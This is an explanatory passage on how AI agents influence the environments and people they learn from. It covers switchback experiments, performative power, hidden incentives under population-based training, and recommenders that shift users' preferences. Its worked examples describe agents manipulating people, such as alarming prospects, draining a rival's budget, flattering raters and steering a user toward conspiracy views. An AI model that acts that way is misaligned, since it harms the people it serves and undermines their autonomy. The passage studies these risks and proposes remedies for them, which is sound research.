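If every part of a market affects every other part, the agent can compare time periods instead. A switchback experiment applies one policy to the whole system for one period and then another policy for the next, in random order. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) describes this as a robust way to deal with spillover between units, because all units get the same treatment at any one time.

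The weakness of switchback experiments is carry-over, where a policy's effects continue into the next period. According to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025), the statistician William Cochran first formally discussed the problem in 1939. Suppose a bidder tests doubling its bids, which eventually raises the price of a click by 40 cents. Each day, the price moves half the remaining distance to its new level.

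| Design | Price rise the bidder measures |
|---|---|
| Alternate the bids every day | 13 cents |
| Toss a coin every day | 20 cents |
| Toss a coin every week | 34 cents |
| Toss a coin every week, ignore the first three days | 39 cents |

Daily switching gives the price no time to adjust, so the test misses at least half of the effect. Strict alternation makes this worse, because a high bid always follows a low one. It also prevents the bidder from separating immediate effects from delayed ones, because yesterday's bid is always the opposite of today's. Engineers avoid this by using signals that are "persistently exciting", which *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) defines as varying in enough independent ways over time.

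Longer periods reduce carry-over but leave fewer comparisons. In 28 weeks, the bidder records 196 daily prices but tosses the weekly coin only 28 times. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that the number of observations is a poor guide to a test's power. The paper also provides separate tests for carry-over and for anticipation, where outcomes respond to a switch before it happens.

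Hu and Wager prove that when carry-over effects fade at a steady rate, reducing the error tenfold in a standard design takes about 1,000 times as long, compared with 100 times if there is no carry-over. Ignoring the days just after each switch brings this back to close to 100 times. The experimenter has to know roughly how long effects last to do this, and *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes finding out with a series of switchbacks.

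Some effects are permanent and remain even when the agent pauses. A prospect who has bought the product won't become a new prospect again, and a robot's worn motors won't recover. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists large carry-over, high switching costs and rapidly changing systems among the conditions that can make switchbacks unsuitable.

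### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it can separate | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift or novelty detector | Old and new data | Real change from chance | Very little | Leaves the cause unknown |
| Natural experiment | An unplanned change unrelated to outside conditions | The effect of that one change | None beyond the event itself | The change had the same cause as the shift |
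| Holdout | Groups that don't affect each other | Self-caused from outside shift | Lost business in the holdout | The holdout hears about the campaign |
| Small random changes | Many decisions and a log of each change | Feedback from trends | Slightly worse decisions | Misses effects far from the current policy |
| CheckerBoard detection | Control over most predictions | Feedback on which cases arrive from most other drift | Many wrong predictions | The data have already settled |
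| Past predictions as an input | Logged predictions, with randomness or a known form | Effects of predictions from effects of features | Little, if the records are suitable | Each case allows only one prediction |
| Switchback | Effects that fade in a known time | The policy's total effect from outside trends | Time under the worse policy | Carry-over |

A natural sequence is to use a detector to notice the change, then check the logs for accidental variation, and experiment only if they contain none. A holdout is usually easier to interpret than a switchback if the agent's decisions affect separate groups, but it will be contaminated from the start if they affect a shared price.

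### The cost of probing

One objection to all these experiments is that a probe is an action, so it changes the environment the agent is studying. In *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), a robot strayed further from its path when the experimenters added stronger random signals to its controls. A price experiment may provoke a price war.

But the agent chose the probe and knows its size, so it can measure the probe's effect and allow for it, much as an electric fish subtracts its own pulse from what it senses. The agent can also limit the disturbance in advance. *Recursive Experiment Design* does this for control systems by limiting how far the probing signal can disturb the output when designing it.

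A smaller probe can cost as much overall as a larger one. In the earlier pricing example, choosing between prices of 4.75 and 5.25 by coin toss cost the seller 0.125 a period for about 125 periods, or about 15.6 in total. With prices of 4.875 and 5.125, the cost falls to about 0.03 a period, but the test needs four times as many periods, so the total is the same. The smaller probe spreads the cost out and is less likely to alarm rivals, but the market has more time to change before the result arrives.

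*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes the same trade-off for predictions, where more noise gives a better measurement of feedback but worse predictions. Wager and colleagues give formulas for the loss, which make it possible to set a budget. Suppose the natural variation and the average squared prediction are both 1, and the system makes 10,000 predictions. Ignoring feedback of slope b costs b². Adding noise of variance σ² and correcting for the estimated feedback costs

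1/(10,000σ²) + σ²

The first term comes from errors in the estimate and the second from the noise. Their sum is lowest at σ² = 0.01, where it is 0.02, so the probe is worthwhile if b is above about 0.14. With 100 times as many predictions, that threshold falls to about 0.045.

An agent may therefore be right not to investigate a small effect. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) recounts an older result that even a seller following the best possible long-run plan may never learn its true demand, because further experiments would cost more than it expects to gain. Harrison and colleagues later found a pricing rule that always lets the seller learn the true demand in a simple version of the problem, though the seller may earn less on average.

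A budget works best when effects are smooth and temporary. Small probes don't reveal a threshold further away, such as the daily volume at which Gmail permanently classifies a domain as a bulk sender. Some probes are also unacceptable even within the budget, because other people bear the consequences. For example, randomising credit predictions would give borrowers random interest rates.

Small probes also fail when many copies of an agent share one market. If each of the 10,000 home batteries shifts its selling time at random by a few minutes, the shifts nearly cancel out and the evening price hardly moves.

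## Whether an agent should use its influence on the environment

An agent that has measured its effect on the environment can limit that effect, allow for it, or exploit it. It limits the effect by holding back to keep the self-caused shift small. It allows for the effect by forecasting the shift and planning around any harm, without counting gains from the shift as a reason to act. It exploits the effect by choosing an action for the sake of the shift, when it would reject that action if the environment stayed the same.

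| | Limit | Allow for | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad bidder whose rival has a $90 budget | Bid at most $0.90, so the rival's money lasts all day | Bid $1.00, the value of an impression, and expect ten cheap auctions at the end of the day | Bid $1.80 to empty the rival's budget by noon |
| Sales agent | Send fewer messages, so fewer people tire or complain | Expect fewer replies from the rest of the list, and let a tired audience recover | Alarm prospects about a problem they don't have, because worried people reply more |
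| Seller whose rival's software follows its price | Keep the price at 3.33 | Skip a price cut that the rival would match | Charge 3.57, because the rival will then charge 3.39 |

The bidder earns nothing if it limits its effect, $5 a day if it accounts for it, and $25 a day if it exploits it. It would have no reason to bid $1.80 for something worth $1.00 if the rival's budget were unlimited. Similarly, the seller would lose about 0.11 a period by charging 3.57 if its rival stayed at 3.33, but it gains about 0.10 because the rival raises its price too.

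An agent needs the same forecast to allow for its effect on the environment as it does to exploit that effect. An agent that only maximises profit will therefore start to exploit its influence once its forecasts are good enough, unless its developer changes the objective or restricts its actions.

Some systems are meant to influence their users, such as the educational assistants and therapy chatbots that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) mention in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Fybish and Susnjak describe two views of predictions that change outcomes, which the philosopher Donal Khosrowi calls appraisal and mitigation. The appraisal view treats the influence as potentially good, while the mitigation view aims to counteract it. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because appraisal can let a developer's values undermine a model's credibility and mitigation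 can give up benefits such as preventing hospital readmissions.

### Learning and steering

A model can reduce its performative risk by fitting people better or by making them easier to predict. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate the two. Let φ be the current model and R(φ, θ) the loss that a new model θ would have on the data φ produces. Then

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [PR(θ) − R(φ, θ)]

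The first term measures learning, and the bracket measures steering, the change in loss because θ moves the data.

In the coin example, switching from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss on the existing tosses from 0.2322 to 0.2367. But the steering term of −0.0067 brings the loss down to 0.2300, so the whole improvement comes from making the coin more lopsided. Similarly, a video platform could reward creators for making similar videos every week, because the popularity of such videos is easier to predict.

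The definition of stability holds the data fixed while comparing models, so it doesn't reward a model for changing the data. A stable model can still affect people a great deal. With its stable forecast of 20, the shop sold twice the 10 it would have sold with no shelf space, though no step of the retraining aimed to raise sales. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found a similar side effect in a simulation. A recommender that considered only the next step still moved users' preferences towards one point, though less strongly than a recommender that planned ahead.

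### Measuring the power to steer

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's performative power as the furthest it could move a population, on average, with any one action:

P = max over f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is a person's data now, z_f(u) is what their data would be if the firm took action f, and dist measures how far apart the two are. The data could be clicks, hours of viewing or the features of a creator's videos.

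A firm with low power has little to gain from steering. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit that the data move, the best model for existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest possible. Each model produces data within P of the present data, so any two models produce data at most 2P apart. Moving from one model's data to the other's therefore changes a model's loss by at most 2LP. The proof allows for this change once for each of the two models it compares, which gives 4LP. With L = 1 and P = 0.01, steering could reduce the loss by at most 0.04. A firm with high power does not necessarily have more to gain, because 4LP is only an upper limit.

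In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most power and gains more by personalising its decisions. Two firms with interchangeable services can have no power. Power also depends on what counts as the agent, such as a single home battery or all 10,000 that share one policy.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this kind of power in online search. They recruited 85 people, who installed a browser extension and searched as usual for five months. For each search, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page unchanged, swap two of the top results, or hide shopping boxes or ads. It recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

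Google's first result had a click rate of 43% in its usual place and 24% when moved down one place, a fall of 44% (the paper's introduction gives 42%). Moving it down two places reduced the rate by 63%. The largest fall, 66%, came from moving the result down one place and also showing ads and a shopping box, but this was measured only on the 3.2% of searches where Google would normally show a shopping box.

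Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then estimate how much of a shopping site's traffic Google could redirect. They suppose that 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, that 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two results, and that the average effect is four fifths of 66%. Multiplying these gives about 30%, or about 20% if the 44% effect from ordinary searches replaces the 66%.

These are lower limits on Google's power over clicks, since Google could make much bigger changes. The experiment used only small changes to avoid affecting people's later searches, so it provides no evidence about lasting effects on habits or trust.

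Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a larger experiment that randomly assigned 1,065 people to three groups. For one group, an extension hid the AI-written summaries that Google puts on many results pages. In searches that triggered a summary, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results when it was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, a drop of 38%. They did not search more often to make up the difference, and people who never saw the summaries were just as satisfied. So publishers lost visitors without a measurable benefit to users. Comparing the losses with the benefits is a better way to judge harm than looking at the size of the effect, because a very helpful change could also have a large effect.

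### Incentives that the training method reveals

A training method can reward an agent for steering people even if the developer does not want this. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner does not pursue it, even though doing so would improve the learner's performance. In 2020 they published small "unit tests" that check whether a learner finds a hidden incentive to change the distribution of its own data.

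In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by 1/2 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Cooperating represents changing the environment now to benefit later. The developer wants an agent that considers only the present reward, so the agent passes the test by defecting.

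Ordinary learners almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm adjusts how other algorithms learn. Their outer algorithm, population-based training, ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations with frequent comparisons often failed the test. Each learner still ignored the future, but one that had recently cooperated was in a better environment when the outer algorithm compared scores, so it was more likely to be copied.

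Q-learning sometimes failed even without meta-learning. The agent usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. This made cooperation look better than it was, a mistake similar to the one the agent makes in the two-box example. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. All 30 runs were set up by hand to begin with one memory of a poor result from defecting and with cooperation as the previous move. Without such a setup, the agent always learned to defect.

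Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. The recommender's only task was to predict clicks. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but also made the audience and its interests change faster. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. At equal accuracy, recommenders with population-based training caused more shift than those without it only when accuracy was above 60%, so a recommender seems to need to predict fairly well before it can learn to exploit the incentive to cause shift. Krueger and colleagues built the shift into the simulation, so the result shows only that the training method can increase it.

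One proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then improves the environment for the next learner, raising a competitor's score instead of its own. In the unit tests, swapping brought cooperation close to its normal level, although cooperation still reached 20% when ten learners were compared after every step.

In the news simulation, swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies began with the same users but became different, so the best recommendations differed between them. Swapping also requires more copies than there are steps between comparisons, and the copies must not affect one another. Rotating bidding agents between cities would fail if one rival's budget covered every city, because an agent that drained the rival's budget in one city would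 face a weaker rival in the next.

The learners in these experiments were tiny; in the prisoner's dilemma, the policy was a single number. The experiments are good evidence that a change of training method can reveal an incentive, but weak evidence of how often current AI systems follow one. *COBALT* covers much newer models, but their feedback came from faulty tests, not from a population they could change.

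### Whose preferences count

Influence is especially hard to judge when it changes what people want. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore her earlier request and order fast food.

An agent could go by a person's earlier preferences, which seems to remove any reason for it to change them. The objection is that the agent would then hold people to views they have outgrown. If a therapy chatbot learned a user's preferences while he approved of his own unhealthy thought patterns, it would keep encouraging those patterns even after he stopped approving of them. Going by earlier preferences also doesn't always prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant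 that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

Another answer is to judge the agent's influence by people's later preferences, because people often judge best in hindsight. But the agent can change those preferences. Suppose it can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate now but approve of afterwards. Judged by his later preferences, the agent should do it. Carroll and colleagues see a similar risk when developers train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, because flattery can improve the rating.

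Recommenders that maximise clicks over time in effect evaluate each moment by the user's preferences at that moment. This does not protect Bob either. The first conspiracy video is worth −100 to him and each later one is worth 100, so the agent's total is positive after three videos.

The agent could instead use uninfluenced preferences, the ones the person would have developed without the agent. This lets people change their minds while giving the agent less say in how. However, the agent would then not help people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone, as a good teacher does. Uninfluenced preferences are also hard to observe. The 2022 simulation approximated them with the preferences of users who saw random recommendations.

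Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule that lets the agent act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. The rule protects Bob, but in cases like his it permits only inaction. They compared eight answers in all and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

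### What practical limits cost

Releasing new models less often exposes people to fewer changes but requires more data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare two schedules for a developer who updates a model one data point at a time. If the developer releases every update, cutting the expected squared distance from the stable model a hundredfold takes about 100 times as many releases and 100 times as much data. If the developer collects about k² data points before the kth release, the same reduction takes about 10 times as many releases but 1,000 times as much data. Both schedules approach the same stable model, so people end up changed by the same amount.

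Smaller steps help when people's responses move the outcome in the opposite direction to the forecast. Suppose a traffic app forecasts θ hundred cars an hour on a road, but 22 − 1.2θ hundred come, because drivers avoid roads they expect to be busy. Starting from a forecast of 9, full retraining gives 11.2, 8.56 and 11.73, moving further each time from the stable forecast of 10. Moving only halfway to each new estimate gives 10.1 and then 9.99. But when responses move the outcome in the same direction as the forecast, as in the shop with ε = 1.2, half steps from a start of 0 give 5, 10.5 and 16.55, and the forecasts still grow without limit, though more slowly than with full retraining. Smaller steps also make a model slower to adapt to shifts it did not cause.

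Caps on volume or price moves are simple to enforce. If the sales agent with 1,000 prospects halves its daily limit to 50 messages, it still gets 45 replies in total, but takes 20 days instead of 10. If its rival does nothing, a seller charging 5 would earn 28.1 a period by cutting its price to 3.75. Limiting the cut to 5% reduces those earnings to 26.1, but makes the seller less likely to start a price war. A cap on each move does not limit the total change, since twelve increases of 5% raise a price by 80%. A cap that is safe for one copy of an agent may also be far too loose when 10,000 copies are running.

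The remaining option is to change the objective so that the agent gains nothing from shifting the population. Shortening the agent's planning horizon keeps it from planning slow changes to the population and leaves less time for any influence to increase its reward. But it also makes the agent ignore long-term harms. A recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even if users later lose trust in the recommender. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

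In a 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues instead added two terms to the objective. One scores each recommendation by the user's initial preferences, and the other by the preferences the user would have had without the system's influence.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by uninfluenced preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, original objective | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
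| Next step only, original objective | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, new objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The new objective reduced engagement by 30%. The simulated users were ones for whom manipulation would increase engagement, so the reduction could be quite different for real people. A developer would also have to estimate preferences from behaviour. When the experimenters did this, their model estimated a total score of 7.17 for a recommender trained on the original objective, more than double the true score of 3.36, though it still ranked that recommender below one trained on the new objective.

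Another drawback of scoring an agent by people's initial preferences is that it rewards the agent for keeping people as they are. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to remove the reward for changing people without adding one for preserving them, so that people can still change their minds when they hear good arguments.

How much of the bidder's profit counts as a gain from the shift depends on the baseline. The bidder could make $25 a day by draining its rival's budget. If its objective credits it only with what it would have earned by bidding $1.00, it gives up $20 of that. If the baseline is not bidding at all, it gives up the full $25, because the whole price fall is then self-caused.
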